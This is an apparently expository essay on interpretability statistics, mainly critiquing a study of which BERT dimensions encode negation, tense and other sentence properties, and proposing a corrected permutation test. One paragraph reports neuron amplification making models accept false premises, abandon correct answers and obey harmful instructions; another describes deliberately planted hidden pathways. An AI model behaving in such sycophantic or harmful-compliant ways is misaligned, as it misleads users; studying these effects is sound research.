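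Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a pathway that the network never uses on real text, and that pathway may happen to produce the expected answer. The shifts in multilingual BERT carry this risk. If the averages for two genders are half a standard deviation apart, multiplying the difference by 8 moves the top neuron by four standard deviations.

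In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such pathways into four language models to see whether researchers could detect them. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts and became active only under some interventions. Two common measures of how far the altered activations lay from natural ones poorly identified which successful interventions had worked through a planted pathway. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.62, and it was below 0.5 for every model on a task about gendered pronouns. Staying close to natural activations therefore does not rule out a false success.

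A better check reruns the model while holding later neurons within their normal range for the same answer. If the intervention's effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions failed this check. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on subject–verb agreement failed it in one setting, where Liu and Chen barred the search from using the model's main directions for the task. The check is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

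### Recent tests of neurons chosen by probes

In the H-Neuron study, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. The models generally became more compliant as the factor increased. They more often accepted false premises, followed misleading context, gave up correct answers when challenged and obeyed harmful instructions. The trend was not always smooth, and the researchers suggest that strong amplification may have pushed the activations outside their normal range.

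In their trivia test of Gemma 3 4B, Cavus and colleagues also doubled the selected neurons' activations. They ran the same comparison on biomedical questions with MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model:

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons | 48.2% | 50.4% |

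If these neurons controlled hallucination, switching them off and doubling them should move accuracy in opposite directions. Both interventions lowered accuracy in both models, which looks more like general disruption. In MedGemma, intervening on the random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, twice the size of the drop from switching off the selected ones. The MedGemma result is therefore weak evidence for Cavus and colleagues' conclusion that the selected neurons have a real causal effect. A stronger test would use many random sets and show how much their effects vary.

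Blicharz and Grunwald compared the selected dimensions with many random sets of the same size. When they copied the values of the selected dimensions from AI-generated texts into the activation vectors of human texts, the probe reclassified 1.1% to 8.2% of the human texts as AI-generated, 10 to 16 times the rate for the random sets. Replacing the selected dimensions with their averages reduced accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, so the other dimensions carried most of the same information.

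However, both interventions changed only the stored vectors that the probe reads, and the measured outcome was the probe's decision. Changing dimensions with large coefficients naturally moves a linear probe's output more than changing random ones. The experiment therefore shows which dimensions the probe relies on, but not whether BERT uses them.

Small sets of neurons can nonetheless have large effects on a model's own output. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed their important neurons because these had the sharpest differences in activation between true and false statements. In each of the four models, replacing the activations of one or two such neurons with those from the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. In this case, the model did use neurons that were strongly associated with the label.

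*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients rather than labels to estimate how much each feedforward neuron affects the output. About 100 neurons chosen this way were enough to control subject–verb agreement. When the claim is that the model uses certain neurons, this is a more direct way to choose candidates than a probe, because it ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the output.

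## A published analysis of BERT's 768 dimensions, checked step by step

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, searched BERT's 768 dimensions for the ones that encode negation, tense and seven other properties of a sentence. The paper reports enough numbers for a reader to check its argument. Its paired sentences and control group are strengths that many neuron studies lack.

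### Design and results

Karwa and Singh had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each property. The sentences in each pair differ as little as possible. For example, one negation pair is "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". A control set pairs unrelated sentences, such as "They sound excited" and "The farmer has 20 sheep". They averaged BERT's final-layer activation vectors over all the tokens in each sentence to get 768 numbers per sentence.

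They then gave each dimension an Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score for each property:

EDI = 0.6 × P + 0.2 × M + 0.2 × R

- **P** is the negative logarithm of the p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the differences within pairs by absolute size and checks whether positive differences hold about half of the rank total.
- **M** is the mutual information between the dimension, cut into ten bins, and the sentence's place in its pair (first or second).
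- **R** is the dimension's absolute weight in a logistic probe after recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly fits the probe and drops the dimensions with the smallest weights until 20 remain. Dropped dimensions get zero.

Each term is rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest dimension to 1 for the highest.

To check the ranking, they trained logistic classifiers to tell first sentences from second ones. They started with the top-scoring dimension and added the next until test accuracy reached 95% of the accuracy with all 768. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and on MPNet, a relative of BERT:

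| Property | Top EDI score (BERT) | Accuracy with all dimensions (BERT) | Dimensions needed: BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definiteness | 1.0000 | 94.5% | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Negation | 0.9987 | 99.25% | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Polarity (antonyms) | 0.9947 | 97.75% | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Factuality | 0.9740 | 99.75% | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Voice | 0.9722 | 100% | 30 | 1 | 263 |
| Tense | 0.9405 | 99.75% | 11 | 76 | 17 |
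| Quantity | 0.9316 | 100% | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Intensifier | 0.8911 | 99.25% | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Synonym | 0.8751 | 74.0% | 392 | 26 | 7 |
| Control | 0.3683 | 52.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dimension 544 has the highest negation score. Five of the nine properties need fewer than 12 dimensions in BERT, and the control pairs stay near chance. One dimension is enough for the control only because 95% of 52% is below 50%. Karwa and Singh conclude that specific dimensions robustly encode properties such as negation. The last two columns show that the number of dimensions needed varies greatly between models, although Karwa and Singh describe the results for the other models as similar.

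### Which claim the score tests

P and M are each computed from one dimension at a time, so 80% of the score measures marginal association. R comes from a probe that also includes other dimensions, so it gives evidence about conditional association. A pure suppressor could score little more than the 0.2 available from R, so it would not rank near the top. The combined score has no null hypothesis of its own.

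The pairing makes this a better marginal test than most. In ordinary text, negated sentences may also differ from other sentences in topic or style. Here the two sentences in each pair are the same apart from the edit, so a consistent difference between them must come from the edit. This supports the causal claim that adding "not" changes dimension 544. It doesn't show that BERT uses that dimension, and Karwa and Singh leave ablation to future work.

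The paper's map of relevant dimensions includes only those scoring above 0.8, which gives R more influence than its weight suggests. A dimension that elimination drops can score at most 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so it can't appear on the map, however strong its association with the property. A near-copy of dimension 544 could therefore be left off just because it is redundant. The paper also reports more than 20 dimensions above the cut-off for polarity, which is impossible if elimination keeps only 20. The captions of its figures give the number kept as 25, which would resolve the inconsistency.

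### Units and outlier dimensions

Multiplying a dimension by 10 doesn't change the ranks of its differences or the bin each value falls into, so P and M don't depend on units. R does depend on them, and Karwa and Singh don't mention standardising the dimensions. Eliminating the dimensions with the smallest raw weights tends to discard those with high variance, because they need only small weights to have a large effect.

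Outlier dimensions seem to have had only a limited effect on the scores. *BERT Busters* (2021) identifies dimensions 308 and 381 as outliers in BERT, and neither is among the ten highest-scoring dimensions for any property. The nine top-ten lists also overlap little. Their 36 pairs share seven dimensions in total, compared with about 4.7 expected for random lists, so the score isn't just picking the same few unusual dimensions each time.

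Karwa and Singh's reason for using elimination is weaker. They say that plain logistic regression couldn't capture the complex patterns in the embeddings. But elimination only refits logistic regression on fewer dimensions, so the boundary is still linear. Logistic regression on all 768 dimensions is also at least 94.5% accurate for every property except synonym.

### P-values as weights

Karwa and Singh do not correct for multiple tests, because they use the p-values as weights and not to accept or reject hypotheses. This is a good reason as far as the scores are concerned. A Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by 768, which subtracts the same constant from every −log p, and the rescaling removes that constant. The scores would be identical unless some corrected p-values were capped at 1.

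Within one property, the p-values also rank dimensions sensibly, because every test uses the same 1,000 pairs, so a smaller p-value means a more consistent shift. But the logarithm exaggerates the gap between the top dimensions and the rest, because −log p grows roughly with the square of z. A dimension with half the top z-score gets only about a quarter of the top value of P.

The reason fails where the paper draws conclusions about significance, as it does for both the control and the synonym pairs. Those conclusions need a multiple-testing correction. For the other properties, a correction would probably remove few of the leading dimensions. With 1,000 independent pairs, a dimension passes Bonferroni for 768 tests if positive differences make up at least about 57% of the rank total, or at most about 43% if the shift is negative. Because such a small shift is enough to pass, the size of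 the effect matters more here than its significance.

A bigger problem is that rescaling within each property makes scores incomparable between properties. The dimension with the smallest p-value gets P = 1 whether that p-value is 0.001 or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A top score near 1 therefore means the same dimension leads on all three terms, not that the property has a strong effect on BERT.

A lower top score doesn't imply a weaker encoding. Karwa and Singh interpret the intensifier's top score of 0.8911 as a weaker encoding than negation's 0.9987, but the table shows that the classifiers for the two properties are equally accurate. Definiteness has a perfect top score but the lowest full accuracy of any property except synonym.

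### The control group

The control pairs should show what results the method gives when there is no real structure to detect. Karwa and Singh report that all 768 dimensions had equivalent Wilcoxon p-values for these pairs, so dimension 0 was both the most and the least significant.

When the null is true, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Breheny, Stromberg and Lambert (2018) explain in *p-Value Histograms*, so the smallest of the 768 should be around 0.001. Correlation between dimensions makes p-values cluster, but it doesn't make them all the same. With 1,000 pairs of continuous measurements, even two exactly equal p-values would be unusual.

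Neither the main text nor the appendix explains the tie. A Bonferroni correction with the results capped at 1 could explain it. If the dimensions were independent, all 768 corrected p-values would equal 1 in about 37% of null datasets, and correlation between them would make this more common. But according to the paper, no correction was applied. Rerunning the control with the published code would be the quickest way to find the cause.

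The tie also undermines the main comparison with the control. When every p-value is the same, P has no range to rescale, and it appears to have been set to zero. One control dimension scores exactly 0.2000, which fits a dimension that has the highest value on one of the smaller terms and gets nothing from the other two. With P at zero, the highest possible control score is 0.4. If the p-values had varied, the dimension with the smallest one would have scored at least 0.6 by construction. The control's maximum of 0.3683 is therefore low because of the tie, and it isn't evidence that the other properties' scores are high.

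The synonym pairs could have served as a second control. Karwa and Singh argue that swapping the two sentences of a synonym pair would make no difference, so the labels "first" and "second" are arbitrary. If so, accuracy should be about 50%, but it is 74%. The accuracies in the appendix are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a test set of 400 sentences. The standard error would then be 2.5 percentage points, putting 74% almost ten standard errors above 50%. Perhaps Gemini tends to write the more common word first, or repeats the same synonyms in the same order. Swapping the sentences in a random half of the pairs would remove either pattern and create a true null.

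### Whether scores and accuracies used separate data

Karwa and Singh don't say whether they computed the scores on the training pairs alone. If they also used the test pairs, the evaluation involves double dipping. The accuracies of the 100 lowest-scoring dimensions hint that the scores did include the test pairs.

Uninformative dimensions should give about 50% accuracy. Across ten sets of pairs and three models, 7 of the 30 accuracies are below 45%; chance alone would produce fewer than one. The lowest is 35.75%, for synonyms in GPT-2. MPNet's control gives 41.25%.

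*classification based hypothesis testing* (2016), a blog post on decoding brain scans, describes a mechanism that would explain this. Removing a test set shifts the average of the remaining data away from the test set's average. Suppose a dimension has a low score because its differences average zero over all 1,000 pairs. If the 800 training pairs average +0.01, the 200 test pairs must average −0.04. The classifier then learns the wrong direction for the test pairs and does worse than guessing. This can't happen systematically if the scores come from the training pairs alone.

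Splitting pairs between the training and test sets could have a similar effect. If "The music was calming" is a training example of a first sentence, a classifier may mislabel its pair, "The music was soothing", as a first sentence too. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) calls this kind of error a "design-analysis mismatch", because the split ignores how the experimenter balanced the data. Splitting pairs could explain the synonym result but not the control, where the paired sentences are unrelated.

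For a property like negation, any leak probably changes the top of the ranking very little, since a shift that is obvious in 1,000 pairs is also obvious in 800. A leak matters more at the bottom, because Karwa and Singh use the poor accuracy of the lowest-scoring dimensions to validate the score, and a leak makes that accuracy look worse than it should.

### Random subsets and untrained networks

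The paper compares the top dimensions with the lowest-scoring ones, but not with random subsets. One of its other tests comes close. For each property, Karwa and Singh also trained classifiers on the top 25 dimensions for each of the other sets of pairs. The 25 control dimensions, which have no reason to be related to tense, classified tense with 91.5% accuracy. The 11 best tense dimensions reach at least 94.8%. The ranking does find better dimensions, but plenty of tense information lies elsewhere. (The control was the best of the sets tried on tense, so a typical random 25 would probably do somewhat worse.)

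GPT-2 gives a similar picture. The top 25 dimensions for synonyms classify definiteness with 92.75% accuracy, compared with 95.75% for all 768.

The analysis also lacks a comparison with an untrained BERT, which is especially important for this design. Each negated sentence's average includes the word "not", and even an untrained network gives that word a fixed vector, which shifts each dimension in a consistent direction. As a rough model, suppose a sentence has seven tokens with independent, normally distributed activations, and "not" is one standard deviation above the mean in some dimension. Adding "not" then raises the sentence's average in that dimension more than 99% of the time. Many dimensions would have tiny p-values, and rescaling would give one of them P = 1, before the network had learned anything about negation.

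Definiteness has the same weakness, since the edit usually swaps "the" for "a". Polarity is more convincing because the antonyms vary from pair to pair.

Sentence length is another possible explanation. Negation, intensifiers and the passive voice all add words, which reduces the share of the average that comes from the first token and the full stop. GPT-2 has rogue dimensions that respond strongly to these tokens, so the single GPT-2 dimension that identifies the passive voice may be measuring length. Plotting its activation against the number of tokens would show whether it is.

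### Repetitive sentences

The Wilcoxon test assumes independent pairs. Gemini wrote the sentences in batches of 100, and Karwa and Singh acknowledge that simple, repetitive outputs were hard to avoid. They checked a sample by hand and found that more than 99% of pairs had the right contrast in the right order, but this check didn't test for repetition between pairs.

Suppose the 1,000 pairs consist of 100 groups of ten similar pairs, and differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so every z-score should be divided by about 2.3. A dimension that just passes the Bonferroni cut-off at 3.99 falls to 1.7, which is not significant even for a single test. A dimension with a z-score of 20 falls to 8.5 and still passes.

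Near-copies of training examples in the test set also inflate accuracy. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) describes the equivalent problem for related proteins and recommends keeping each related group entirely in one set or the other.

### Which conclusions survive

| Conclusion | Assessment |
|---|---|
| A linear classifier can tell the two sentences apart for eight properties | Survives, though repetition may inflate the accuracies |
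| Dimension 544 shifts consistently when a sentence is negated | Very likely, but needs a corrected test that allows for repetition |
| A few dimensions are unusually informative | Plausible, but needs random subsets and a clean split |
| Training taught BERT to represent negation in a few dimensions | Needs a comparison with untrained networks |
| BERT encodes negation more strongly than intensifiers | Unsupported, because the scores are not comparable |
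| The order of synonym pairs leaves no trace in BERT | Contradicted by the 74% accuracy |

The most useful addition would be a test for the second conclusion, which the paper's main claims depend on. It can use the existing sentences, and it corrects for all 768 dimensions:

1. Put pairs with nearly the same wording into one group.
2. For each pair and dimension, subtract the first sentence's activation from the second's. Average these differences within each group.
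3. For each dimension, compute a t-statistic, which is the mean of the group averages divided by its standard error.
4. Flip a coin for each group. On heads, reverse the sign of its averages in all 768 dimensions at once, which is equivalent to swapping the first and second sentences. Recompute every t-statistic and record the largest absolute value.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are 999 recorded values, and use them to compute a corrected p-value for dimension 544, as in the maximum-statistic method for shuffled labels.

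Sign flipping requires errors that are independent and symmetric around zero (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*). The test flips whole groups together to meet the independence condition. Symmetry follows from the null hypothesis that swapping the sentences makes no difference. The EDI score would be a poor statistic for this test because rescaling guarantees a maximum of at least 0.6 in every round, barring ties.

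The next step is to run the same procedure on the control pairs. Their uncorrected p-values should be scattered between 0 and 1, and the smallest corrected p-value should be above 0.05 in about 95% of control sets. If all 768 p-values are tied again, there is a mistake in the data or the code, and the negation results can't be used until someone finds it.
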